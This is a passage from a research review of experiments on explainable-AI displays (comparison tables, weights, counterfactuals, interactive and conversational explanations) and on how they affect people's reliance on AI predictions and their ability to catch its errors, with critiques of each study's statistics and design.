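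Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they varied the number of comparables but did not separately test the effect of the AI's errors on those comparables. They cite earlier work in which such errors changed people's decisions and trust. They also left open whether it matters if the counterfactuals all point in the same direction. Both the errors and the directions could matter more in a table with several comparables and many steps. The participants were members of the general public, but Zhang and colleagues don't recommend the tables to lay people for everyday tasks. They compare the tables to visual analysis tools for professionals, who could do better or worse with them than the participants did.

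Zhang and colleagues planted no errors in the experiment and did not separately analyse the cases in which the AI was badly wrong, but they could still analyse those cases with the answers they have. The tenth of cases with the largest AI errors should account for about 660 of the 6,600 answers, or roughly 165 for each version of the table. For these answers, the researchers could calculate how far the midpoint of each range was from the AI's prediction, and whether it had moved towards the actual value. If trace participants stayed closest to the AI in these cases too, the trace table would have made the AI's worst predictions harder to catch, even though it gave the best estimates overall.

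## Experiments on catching errors and relying on AI estimates

The salary experiment had no planted errors and no group without an explanation. Other experiments had planted errors, a group without an explanation, or both. None of them used a step-by-step table, but they showed people similar cases with known outcomes, the weight the AI gave to each attribute, or counterfactuals, so each is relevant to one part of the table.

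### Similar people with known incomes

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports the closest human test of checking through residuals. Thirteen participants used nine attributes, including occupation, education and weekly hours, to judge whether each of 16 Americans earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged all 16 without help, then again with the AI's prediction and an explanation. The explanation was a bar chart of LIME weights for eight of the Americans and, for the other eight, the two most similar people in the training data, with the AI's prediction and the actual income class of each. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, three in each set of eight.

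In a yes-or-no task, a residual shows only whether the prediction was right or wrong. The display with similar people is therefore much like a comparison table with an error row but no adjustments.

Participants were right 61.1% of the time alone, 60.6% with weights and 71.1% with similar people. The AI was right on 62.5% of these cases. The counts that Chen and colleagues published also allow a split by whether the AI was right:

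| Share of right answers | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 73% | 41% |
| With the AI and weights | 86% | 18% |
| With the AI and similar people | 91% | 38% |

Seeing similar people helped participants because they followed the AI more often when it was right. They caught no more of its errors than they had alone, but they avoided most of the drop in errors caught that came with seeing the weights. The comparison slightly favors the similar people because the AI's errors in that set were easier to catch. Working alone, participants had judged 18 of those 39 cases correctly (three cases for each of 13 participants), compared with 14 of 39 in the set with weights.

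The same counts show what happened when the AI's record on the similar people did or did not give a warning:

| AI's predictions for the two similar people | Right answers when the AI was wrong, before and after | Right answers when the AI was right, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 7, then 11 of 13 | No such cases |
| One wrong | 5, then 1 of 9 | 10, then 10 of 16 |
| Both right | 6, then 3 of 17 | 37, then 49 of 49 |

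When the table showed two wrong predictions for similar people, participants nearly always acted on the warning. This happened with a third of the AI's errors and none of its 65 correct predictions. In the other 26 cases where the AI was wrong, participants' correct answers fell from 11 to 4. Seeing that the AI had been right about some or all of the similar people apparently reassured them, and they gave up correct judgements. The imaginary salary model that overestimates hybrid workers' pay by $60,000 would create this situation, because all of its comparables have residuals of zero.

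It is less certain that participants reasoned from the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong about both similar people, their actual incomes were usually also evidence against its prediction for the person in question, so participants could have copied those incomes without thinking about the AI. One participant reported trusting the actual incomes more than the AI's predictions. Copying alone would not have produced a high score, because using the most similar person's actual income gives 63% accuracy. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to show all participants the actual incomes but show only half of the participants the AI's predictions for the same people.

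Participants were right in 74 of 104 cases. They would have been right in 78 (75%) if they had followed the AI except when it was wrong about both similar people. This rule comes from the same data it is tested on, so it would probably do a little worse on new cases.

The participants' advantage over the AI also depends on how many errors the researchers included. On ordinary cases, this model is right 80.8% of the time. If people reacted to its right and wrong predictions as they did in the study, the expected accuracy with similar people would be

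0.808 × 90.8% + 0.192 × 38.5% = 80.7%

That is practically the AI's own accuracy. People with the weights would reach about 73%, and would do better to accept every prediction.

Chen and colleagues call their statistics exploratory, and for incomes the gain over working alone fell just short of significance (p = .07). Most participants were highly educated and had experience of machine learning. They thought aloud as they worked and always saw the AI on their second attempt at a case. Another 13 participants, who guessed professions from biographies, showed a similar pattern, with accuracy of 60.0% alone, 64.4% with weights and 71.2% with similar biographies. When the AI was wrong about two similar biographies, it was again always wrong about the case itself, and participants were right in 9 of those 10 cases.

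Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that exposing errors helps people who know little about the subject, like the participants in the energy pilot. The five people who scored lowest alone went from 43.8% to 52.5% with similar cases, still well below the AI's 62.5%. But the lowest scorers in any group tend to improve on a second attempt, because bad luck contributed to their first score.

Salary and energy tables would rarely give such a clear warning. Numerical predictions nearly always have some residual, and two unrelated residuals have the same sign half the time. Four all have the same sign in one case out of eight. A salary analyst therefore has to judge whether the errors are unusually large, whereas Chen and colleagues' participants only had to see that both predictions were wrong. When one prediction was right and the other wrong, those participants caught one error in nine.

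Some participants asked the researchers to highlight the differences between the similar people and the person they were judging, or to show the effect of each difference. A trace does both. The study doesn't show whether a trace would have helped them, and 7 of the 11 participants who preferred the weights had actually done better with similar cases.

### Visible weights and an overpriced apartment

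Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues posted their four experiments on apartment prices in 2018 and published them in 2021. The experiments remain the best-known evidence that an explanation can make an error harder to catch. In total, 3,800 people estimated prices with the help of a regression model. Everyone who had the model saw the same predictions, but only some also saw its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot.

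The critical case was the invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, which few buyers would pay. Participants who were shown the model's weights could see the cause of this error. Yet in the first experiment, with 1,250 people, they stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those who weren't shown the weights (p = .003). The researchers then divided all prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people, and found the same result with 750 new participants.

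People's estimates for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms could be compared with its actual price. People who had the model were less accurate on this apartment than people who had no model, and those who also saw the model's weights were even less accurate. On ordinary apartments, having the model made people much more accurate, although they would have done even better by copying its predictions.

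Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, in which people busy with a screen full of numbers overlook what is odd about the case. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen or stated. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before seeing it. Those who could see the weights guessed better, so on the odd apartment they started from a number that was too high. Those without weights assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout and started lower.

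In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices themselves before they learned about the model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. Guessing first may have made people look harder at each apartment. But it also replaced the old anchor with each person's own estimate, so the result could be due to closer attention, the different anchor, or both.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, did not ask participants to guess the model's output. Half of them saw a red message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among the rest, those who saw the model's weights again stayed closer to its inflated predictions than those who didn't, by about 0.37 standard deviations for the apartment from the earlier experiments and 0.35 for an even odder one of only 350 square feet. Anchoring on one's own guess therefore can't be the whole explanation.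 Participants who saw the message corrected the model more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

That is good support for overload on one apartment and weak support on the other. To test whether the message changed the effect of the weights, one can subtract the two t statistics and divide by √2, if the standard errors were about equal with and without the message. This gives (3.65 − 0.00) ÷ √2 = 2.6 for the earlier apartment, which is significant, and (3.51 − 1.64) ÷ √2 = 1.3 for the smaller one, which is not. The experiment also doesn't rule out another explanation, that people who see how a model reached a price find it more credible. The red message might have countered that too, by giving them a reason to doubt the model.

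Later studies have found the same harm only in some settings. Chen and colleagues' participants did much worse with weights when the AI was wrong. But according to *Exploring the impact of explainable AI*, the evidence on whether such explanations improve accuracy or reduce overreliance is still inconclusive.

If a trace started from a similar apartment with one bathroom, it would show the same fault as +$700,000 beside the change from one bathroom to three. Participants given the list of weights had to do this multiplication themselves and notice the result. The trace does the multiplication, but a reader still has to find the figure among the others and judge whether it is reasonable.

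### Counterfactuals without known cases

Röber and colleagues tested counterfactuals that start from the house being priced and show what would lower the AI's prediction by €50,000. These counterfactuals involve no other house and no residual, so the study comes close to testing counterfactuals on their own. Each participant saw either no explanation, importance scores for each attribute, a counterfactual with single values, or a counterfactual with ranges. The houses had ten attributes, and the model's R² of 0.77 is close to that of the house-price model in the Comparables study.

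The researchers rescaled participants' errors so that the results are roughly in standard deviations. Compared with no explanation:

| Explanation | Change in error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Importance scores | −0.097 | .163 |
| Counterfactual with single values | −0.123 | .079 |
| Counterfactual with ranges | −0.164 | below .05 |

Röber and colleagues conclude that ranges are clearly superior, but they also report no significant differences between the types of explanation. The first two p-values imply a standard error of about 0.07. With that standard error, the 0.041 advantage of ranges over single values could easily be due to chance, and the p-value for ranges is about .02, which is borderline after correcting for three comparisons. A trace consists of counterfactuals with single values, which may have a small benefit, but the study does not establish one.

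Another reason for caution is that the paper gives two different targets for the counterfactuals, €50,000 below the house's true value in one sentence and €50,000 below the predicted value in the next. If the first is correct, the explanations contained information about the answer. The researchers also removed extreme estimates before the analysis, and some of these may have come from people who had sharply rejected a prediction.

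With all ten attributes visible, ranges multiplied a person's estimated odds of choosing the AI by about 54 (coefficient 3.989). The statistical model gives each person a separate baseline, so if most people nearly always make the same choice, the groups' average rates can differ much less than this figure suggests. When the researchers hid three of the attributes, the groups no longer differed, and every group chose the AI in more than half of the trials.

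More importantly, participants chose whether to delegate the house to the AI before they saw its prediction, so they could not have caught an error in it when they made that choice. Delegation may have been sensible, since participants generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy, which they say a test of calibrated trust would require.

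Le, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, used counterfactuals to explain how certain an AI is. One of their examples is a person whom the AI expects to earn less than $50,000. The table shows that its confidence is 91.5% because the person is divorced or widowed, and would be 94.4% for someone who had never married and 43.6% for someone married. If P is the probability that the AI gives to one of the two answers, then

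confidence = |2P − 1|

so a confidence of 91.5% means a probability of about 96%, and a confidence of 0 means a coin toss.

The income task had 90 participants, as did a second task about which employees would leave a company. In each task, 30 participants saw a table, 30 saw a graph and 30 saw no explanation. They then picked which of three people the AI was most confident about. Both kinds of explanation improved performance in both tasks, and the table did about as well as the graph. A randomly chosen participant with the table had about a 70% chance of outscoring one without an explanation in the income task, and over a 90% chance in the employee task.

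This is evidence that people can learn from counterfactuals what a model will do in a new case, but the comparison favored the group that saw them. The control group saw only the attributes and the predicted class, so it had no information about the AI's confidence. In the published example, the three people differ only in marital status, the attribute that the table had just explained.

Participants also reported more trust with the explanations, although they had learned nothing about whether the predictions were true. The increase is doubtful for the income table. Le and colleagues report p < .001 with an effect size of 0.21, but an effect of that size with 30 people per group would give a p-value of about .16. They probably counted each person's eight trust ratings as separate observations.

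A study by Warren and colleagues, which Kenny and colleagues summarise, also had people predict new cases after training, in this case blood alcohol levels. Accuracy was 63.6% after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal explanations and 59.0% after no explanations. The gain is small but in the same direction as Le and colleagues' result. Röber and colleagues found no such gain for house prices, where participants had to keep track of ten attributes and give a number.

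### Counterfactuals and wrong clinical advice

Of these studies of counterfactuals, Lee and Chew's *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* tested error detection most directly. Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke survivors lifting a hand to the mouth and scored the quality of the movement. They then saw the AI's score and could change their own. One version of the interface added a chart of the three most important measurements. The other added the same chart and a description of how the measurements would have to differ for the AI to give another score. Each person judged eight cases with each version, and the AI was wrong on five of the eight.

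Lee and Chew report that the counterfactuals reduced overreliance by 21%. That figure is the increase in right decisions as a share of all 136, including those where the AI was right. A clearer picture comes from dividing the additional rejections by the number of wrong and right AI scores that people saw:

| Additional rejections with counterfactuals | Therapists | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI scores | 11 of 35 (31%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
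| Right AI scores | 6 of 21 (29%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

The therapists rejected both wrong and right scores more often, by almost the same amount. They became more sceptical without clearly getting better at telling them apart, and this improved their results only because most of the scores were wrong. The laypeople seem to have become more selective.

Another result in the paper makes the laypeople's improvement look much smaller. When the AI was wrong, seeing its advice lowered laypeople's F1 score, a measure of accuracy out of 100, by 18.0 points with the chart alone and by 14.0 with counterfactuals. Therapists' scores fell by 8.6 and 2.8 points. These figures compare each person's final scores with their first scores. The 4-point difference for laypeople is hard to reconcile with 56% more rejections, unless their first scores were already much better in the version with counterfactuals,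 perhaps because its cases were easier.

Participants also took longer to decide with counterfactuals, 75 seconds on average instead of 57, and found the interface more frustrating. They rated their trust at 45 out of 100, compared with 74 for the chart alone. Lee and Chew regard the lower rating as better calibrated because the AI was right in only 37.5% of cases. But a trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy, and participants may have disliked the text, which one therapist said could be more confusing.

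### What an average effect can hide

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. People who had an AI prediction with an explanation scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no AI. Most of that gain came from the prediction. The explanation added 0.09 standard deviations compared with the prediction alone (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with both has a 52.5% chance of outscoring a random person with only the prediction.

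Haag also separated the types of explanation:

| Explanation added to the AI's prediction | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Weights or importance of attributes | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar or typical cases | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The differences between these types could easily be due to chance. Study quality mattered more. Studies with a high risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting, had an average effect of 0.28, while those with a low risk had an average of 0.05, which is not significantly different from zero.

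These averages apply only loosely to salary or energy estimates, because Haag included only tasks with right and wrong answers. He also left out experiments in which the same person used several kinds of support, such as Chen and colleagues' and Lee and Chew's. His category of similar cases doesn't separate displays that reveal the AI's errors from displays that don't.

Average accuracy can rise even as people catch fewer errors, if an explanation makes them accept more of a mostly accurate AI's answers, right or wrong. In a medical diagnosis experiment reported by the news site DHInsights, fluent explanations made people follow the AI more both when it was right and when it was wrong. Laypeople saw the AI's answer alone or with an explanation written by a language model. When the AI was right, the explanations improved their accuracy by 13.4%, more than the answer alone or similar images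 did. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanations and by 14.6% with the answer alone. Fluent text is very different from a table of numbers, but a trace whose steps all look reasonable could be persuasive in a similar way.

### Too much information or too little evidence

Information overload explains Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' results fairly well, including their finding that people who saw all eight weights of the larger model did worst even on ordinary apartments. As a general account of why explanations fail, it fits the other experiments less well. Chen and colleagues' participants did better when they read 18 attribute values for the two similar people, plus two predictions and two actual incomes, than when they saw a chart of nine bars. When Lee and Chew added text to a chart, participants took longer to read it but accepted fewer wrong scores.

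A result from Cau and Spano (2025) also fits poorly with the overload account. They measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of individual predictions reduced overreliance among people with a low need for cognition and increased it among people with a high one. If the amount of information were the main problem, one would expect the opposite.

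Exposed residuals, meaning the AI's visible errors on similar cases, explain Chen and colleagues' results better, because participants caught errors mainly where the AI had been wrong about both similar people. Chen and colleagues use the same idea to explain why an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin found no advantage for similar cases over weights. Wang and Yin showed only cases that the AI had predicted correctly, so participants saw no errors that could have warned them. But they also always showed one case from each predicted class, which made the actual outcomes less useful as a guide. Their result is therefore equally consistent with people copying the outcomes of similar cases. Residuals can't explain the apartment experiments, because no group saw any.

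The two accounts are compatible if catching an error depends on how easily a person can find a clue that the prediction is wrong. For the odd apartment, the clue was the layout, and the weights drew attention away from it until the red message brought it back. In the income task, people could see two wrong predictions next to the two actual incomes without calculating anything. An explanation without such a clue mostly changes how inclined people are to follow the AI in general, as the counterfactuals did for Lee and Chew's therapists.

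In a salary table, the error row can help users catch a bad estimate, but it is a single line that other entries can clutter. With four comparables and three steps for each, opening every trace adds 12 columns of six attributes, and most of the entries repeat the previous column. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them, as the Comparables interface does with its intermediate cases. They also suggest warning users about unusual inputs, which a salary table could do when an employee has a rare combination of country and job title.

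The interface could also limit when it warns users. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) tested counter-explanations, which give reasons against the AI's answer, and displayed them only when a user's trust was high, with a threshold of 8 out of 10. Overreliance fell and accuracy rose in almost all settings tested. A comparison table could similarly point out large residuals in the same direction just as a user is about to accept the prediction.

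None of this helps when the comparables' residuals are small but the AI is badly wrong. In Chen and colleagues' study, people caught only 3 of the 17 errors that occurred when the AI had been accurate on both similar people. In a salary table, only the steps could reveal such an error. No experiment has yet measured how many people catch a planted error that is visible in a step. The nearest evidence is the $350,000 bathroom, which participants could see and which made them less likely to correct the price. Those participants were laypeople looking at a list of weights, and a pay specialist who sees +$60,000 beside "hybrid" might react quite differently.

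## Experiments that separate interaction from information

The trace table hides its intermediate cases until the user clicks a button. If people do better with such a table, the information they reveal could be helping them, or the clicking itself could, because people who explore on their own may think harder about what they find. A designer needs to know which, because she can print useful information on the screen without requiring clicks. Interaction takes users time and effort, so it should have some benefit of its own.

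Many experiments can't separate the effect of interaction from the effect of information, because they compare an interactive display with a static one that contains less information. A fair test gives both groups the same information and varies only how they can interact with it.

Researchers also use "interaction" for different activities. In the trace table, a user opens details that the program has already calculated. Other tools let her change an input, say from remote to hybrid work, and see a new prediction. Others let her control how a program generates counterfactuals, for example by having it keep the job title fixed and look for other changes that would alter the prediction.

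Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, showed 24 people mock-up explanations of an AI that identifies birds in photographs. Participants preferred explanations with extra labels that appeared under the mouse pointer to static ones, but half of them found it overwhelming to edit the bird and watch the explanation change. The bird had six features with two options each, which gave 64 possible birds. In 61 of 72 trials, participants coped by changing one feature at a time and undoing each change before trying the next, whereas a trace keeps the earlier changes.

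Ratings of how well people understood the model did not differ significantly between the displays. The pop-up labels supplied details that the static version left out, so the displays did not give the same information.

### Equal access to counterfactuals

Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, came closest to a fair test. They asked 64 students in technical subjects to work out how a model used five attributes, labelled A to E, to predict a yes-or-no outcome. Only A, B and C affected the outcome. The meaningless labels kept participants from relying on what they already knew about salaries or loans.

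Each participant had 30 minutes to explore ten cases. For each case, they could ask the program as often as they liked for a list of ten counterfactuals, each a small set of changes that would reverse the prediction. Five sliders determined which attributes the program tended to change and which it left alone. One group always got the standard settings, one got random settings that changed with every request, and one set the sliders themselves.

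| Group average | Standard settings | Random settings | Own settings | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases selected plus lists requested | 63 | 99 | 124 | Yes |
| Seconds spent per case | 65 | 114 | 52 | Yes |
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 | No |
| Satisfaction with explanations (out of 7) | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 | No |
| Self-reported understanding (out of 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 | Yes |
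| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 | Yes |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 | Yes |

In the three-part test of objective understanding, participants identified the attributes that affected the outcome, predicted the outcome for new cases, and chose the change most likely to reverse a prediction. The groups' total scores were practically the same (F = 0.23), and their scores on each part didn't differ significantly. Participants averaged 2.3 to 2.5 points on a part described as having two questions, so Kölmel and colleagues probably swapped the lengths of two parts in their description of the test. This small error doesn't affect the totals.

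The study was small, with 64 people in three groups, and the paper reports no power analysis. A study of this size has only about a 40% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Raising that to 80% would take about 160 people. "No significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that control makes no difference.

People who set the sliders scored 0.3 points lower than people with standard settings. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% interval of about −1.2 to +0.6 for this difference, so control may have helped slightly or done some harm, but a gain of a full point is unlikely. The difference in frustration is much clearer. It was 3.5 points higher among people who set the sliders, which is more than one standard deviation.

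Everyone could request unlimited counterfactuals for the same cases, but what they saw differed between groups. The standard settings always favour the smallest overall changes, so the group using them had little chance to see how the model behaves when, say, attribute A has to stay the same. That group also requested only about one list per selected case, while people with random settings requested nearly three. The groups with varied settings thus had somewhat more to learn from but still scored no higher. A stricter experiment would record the settings that one participant chooses and replay them to another, so that both see the same counterfactuals but only the first has control.

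People with standard settings felt they understood the algorithm best, although they scored no better than the others. Kölmel and colleagues suggest an illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to overestimate how well one understands a complicated system. But participants rated a statement about "the application's algorithm", and those with five sliders may have counted the sliders as part of it. They could then have given lower ratings because they had more to understand.

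The task may also have been too easy for control to matter, since it had only five attributes and most participants did well. A salary model with dozens of countries and job titles gives users more to explore, but the number of settings also makes it easier to get lost.

### Where other studies found gains

In *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) used a game in which players choose leaves from five plants to feed an alien, and a model predicts whether the diet is healthy. Two groups could set a range for each plant, and a program then suggested a better diet within those ranges. A control group played without suggestions. Of the 101 participants, 70 remained in the analysis.

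Both groups that received counterfactual suggestions were better than the control group at identifying the plants that mattered, and they fed the alien better. Kölmel and colleagues cite this as evidence that counterfactuals work better with user feedback. The experiment can't show that, because both groups with counterfactuals gave feedback, and the control group, which got no counterfactuals, had much less information. A suggested diet was also a ready-made solution to the feeding task, so the better feeding scores don't necessarily reflect better understanding.

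Comparing the two groups with suggestions is more useful, because they specified ranges in the same way but got their suggestions from different programs. One group fed the alien significantly better than the other (p = .022), which suggests that the content of the counterfactuals mattered. The two groups identified the relevant plants about equally well.

*Outcome-Explorer* (Hoque and Mueller, 2021) also kept the interaction much the same and changed the explanation. Its 18 participants had to reach a target prediction, such as reducing a house price from $35,000 to $25,000, by changing as few inputs as possible and by as little as possible. They all used two displays that let them change the inputs and see the new prediction. One display showed the importance of each input as bars calculated with SHAP. The other was a diagram with arrows showing how the inputs affected one another and the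 price.

With the arrows, participants changed inputs that had no effect 47% less often (3.0 times on average, down from 5.7), and those changes were 36% smaller. The bars had correctly shown that these inputs had zero importance, but some participants suspected that they might matter later or act through other inputs. The arrows removed this doubt by showing which routes to the outcome were closed. The arrows therefore gave participants information that the bars did not, and this seems to have produced the gain. The gain was limited, because the total number of changes, including those to useful inputs, did not differ significantly.

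Kölmel and colleagues summarise two further positive results. In 2019, Cheng and colleagues found that people understood a model for student applications better when they could adjust its explanations with sliders, though they took longer. Each slider position produces a new display, so the slider group had more information unless the static version contained a matching set of displays. In 2023, Bove and colleagues found that people who explored several counterfactuals for a loan decision understood it better and were more satisfied than people who saw only one. This study deliberately compared more information with less. Its result could support showing several comparables or traces, but not a particular way of opening them.

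### Changing inputs and asking questions

The largest of these experiments gave people extra information and control, and still found no benefit. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release, and to guess professions from short biographies. The static explanation coloured the attributes or words that had influenced the AI. The interactive one also showed their numerical weights and let people edit a defendant's attributes or delete words from a biography to see whether the prediction changed.

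People with interactive explanations were no more accurate, and they agreed with the AI's wrong predictions just as often. An improvement could have come from either the weights or the editing, but since there was none, neither had much effect unless one helped and the other did equal harm. With 216 people per version in each of the three datasets, the experiment could reliably detect differences of about a third of a standard deviation, so this is much stronger evidence of no benefit than Kölmel and colleagues' result.

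People with AI help were less accurate than the AI alone on cases that resembled its training data. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases, such as defendants younger than any in the training data, but no version of the explanation made people significantly more accurate than the AI. Participants still found the interactive version more useful in both tasks about defendants. Those who used it were more likely to list age among the attributes that had most influenced them in one of these tasks, and race and sex in the other. Liu and colleagues suspect that experimenting reinforced existing biases. A salary analyst who can change any input might similarly keep testing the attribute she already distrusts and overlook the one that is wrong.

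A user can also ask questions instead of editing attributes. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people each judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice. One group got only the advice. Another could look up five types of explanation in a dashboard, including importance scores, counterfactuals and a tool for changing inputs. Three groups got the same five types through a chat. Two of the chats followed a script, and one of these scripts also referred to the participant's stated reasons for the first decision. GPT-4 ran the third chat. The AI alone was right 70% of the time.

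| Group | Accuracy | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice only | 62% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Scripted chat | 67% | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Scripted chat about the user's reasons | 64% | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 63% | 0.48 | 0.11 |

Relative self-reliance, or keeping a correct first answer despite wrong advice, fell by about half or more in every group that saw explanations. Accuracy hardly changed, because people also accepted more of the AI's correct advice. The self-reliance rates are rough because the AI was wrong about only three applications, so each person's rate rests on at most three cases.

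Comparing the dashboard with the scripted chats tests the effect of interaction, because both offered roughly the same information. Neither understanding nor trust differed significantly between them, so the tests don't support the claim in He and colleagues' abstract that chat led to better understanding and higher trust. The chats also had an advantage, because participants had to view at least two types of explanation per conversation. People with the plain scripted chat spent 52 minutes on the study, compared with 34 for those with the dashboard.

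GPT-4 explained the results in its own words, so the group using it did not have the same information as the others. This group was worse at identifying the attributes that most influenced the AI's predictions than every other group given explanations, and it resisted wrong advice significantly less often than the dashboard group. GPT-4's fluent answers may have made the AI's advice more convincing without helping people understand the model.

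A chat may help by directing people to the right number. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026) compared a chat and a dashboard that gave access to the same explanations of a heart disease model. When asked what had contributed most to one patient's prediction, four of five participants answered correctly with the chat. With the dashboard, all five named the attribute that mattered most across all patients, which was displayed in a neighbouring panel. Five people are far too few for a firm conclusion, and one of them described the chat's language model when asked about the model that predicts heart disease. Still, giving people the same information on screen doesn't guarantee that they read the same parts of it. A user of a trace table could similarly mistake the value in an intermediate column for the final estimate.

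### The missing comparison for the trace table

None of these experiments tested expandable steps like those in the trace table. The salary experiment can't isolate their effect either, because the trace version also had different adjustment figures.

Opening the steps may reveal less than expected, because the user can already see the adjustments, such as an implausible $60,000 for hybrid work. If each attribute changes only once, as in the published tables, the intermediate columns add only the order of the changes and the values along the way.

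But the size of an adjustment can depend on the order, as in the Titanic example. Suppose the comparable works in person in the United States and the employee in question has a hybrid job in India. The adjustment for hybrid work applies to a hypothetical employee in India if the program changes the country first, and to one in the United States if it changes the country last. A $15,000 premium might seem generous on an American salary but absurd on an Indian one, and readers can tell which salary it applies to only from the open columns.

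The missing experiment would show two groups the same trace adjustments and final estimates, but let only one group expand the steps. A company could use the result to decide whether to include the button. To learn why the button helps or doesn't, researchers would need a third group whose columns are open from the start. Comparing this group with people who see no steps would measure the value of the information, while comparing it with people who have to click would measure the effect of the interaction, because both groups have the same information available.

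Such an experiment would have to be large, because expandable steps can help only people who open them, and some users leave the columns closed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, a study needs roughly

people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

If opening the steps improves a person's performance by 0.4 standard deviations and everyone opens them, 98 people per group are enough to detect the difference. If only half the people open them, the average difference shrinks to 0.2 and the study needs about 390 per group. The salary and house-price experiment had about 82 people for each version of the table.

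The experiment would also need two kinds of planted errors. Some should be implausible for any employee, so people can catch them from the adjustments alone. Others should be implausible only for the hypothetical employee the adjustment applies to, like the $15,000 premium in India. If open columns help people catch only the second, order-dependent kind, the benefit comes from the information. If people who have to click also catch more of the first kind than people whose columns are already open, the clicking itself has probably made them look more closely.

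## Think-aloud sessions, interviews and design studies

Zhang and colleagues studied how people use an expandable table by asking 25 university students to think aloud while using one. The students were 20 to 29 years old and studied subjects including law, chemistry and computer science. Two studied real estate, and a third had experience of valuation. In an hour, each tried two or three of the four versions of the table on houses, salaries or the energy use of buildings. They practised on two or three cases with the actual value revealed, then judged three to five without it. If the researchers assigned the versions evenly, only 13 to 19 students saw the trace.

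Sessions like these are good for discovering strategies and obstacles. If one user in ten has a certain habit, there is a 93% chance that at least one of 25 people will show it. But the students decided for themselves what to mention, so their comments can't be used to estimate how common each strategy or obstacle was. Zhang and colleagues report no scores for the sessions, so it is unknown whether any strategy improved the estimates.

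### How the students checked a prediction

Some students used only the one or two most similar comparables. One said two were enough because the third house differed in so many attributes. Ignoring the other comparables discards information, but the later experiment gives this approach some support, since people's errors fell with a second comparable and rose with a fourth.

Students also noticed when the AI's errors on the comparables all went the same way. One raised an estimate above the AI's prediction because the AI had been too low on every comparable, a correction that those errors justify. Another saw mixed errors and found it "difficult to really infer from these". But mixed errors suggest that the AI has no consistent bias on such cases, which is a reason to stay near its prediction and give a wide range.

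These students saw unadjusted comparables. With a trace table, the same strategy can correct for an error twice. Suppose the AI predicts $100,000 for an employee and was $10,000 too low on every comparable. A faithful table's estimate is $110,000, which already includes the $10,000 correction, so an analyst who adds another $10,000 to "correct the AI" ends up at $120,000. A note on the screen could warn users to apply the correction to the AI's prediction, not the table's estimate.

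One student with linear adjustments would "check whether the adjustment direction makes sense" and then "follow the reconciled price". This quick check catches only adjustments in the wrong direction. The $44,800 adjustment for moving a house 0.05 miles closer to downtown would pass, because houses nearer the centre often cost more.

Another student rejected a salary table that gave education a large weight, arguing that a degree should matter less after 25 years of work. This is the best example in the sessions of someone using knowledge of the subject to find an implausible factor. But the student was using the regression version, whose weights come from the comparables' recorded salaries and not from the AI. The student blamed "the model" for a fault in the explanation, a mistake that could lead a user to reject a good prediction.

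The strategies catch different faults:

| Possible fault | Compare the AI's errors on similar cases | Check an adjustment's direction | Check an adjustment's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI too low on a whole neighbourhood | Can reveal it | No | No |
| $44,800 for 0.05 miles | No | No | Can reveal it |
| $60,000 too much for hybrid work, all comparables in person | No | No | Can reveal it |
| Warmer air below freezing adds 0.46 kWh | No | Can reveal it | No |

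### Leaving the steps closed

Students praised the trace, and one found it easier than a single combined adjustment because each step had less to look at. But three students called it overwhelming, and one of them also complained of too much information. Students typically kept the extra columns closed but were glad to have them.

One student came to trust the adjusted prices after a few practice cases. He then felt "lazy" about opening the table, especially when there were three or four comparables.

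He had little basis for his confidence. If an AI makes a serious error in one case out of ten, there is a 73% chance that three practice cases will include none. After three perfect cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of serious errors is still 63%. After twenty, it would be 14%.

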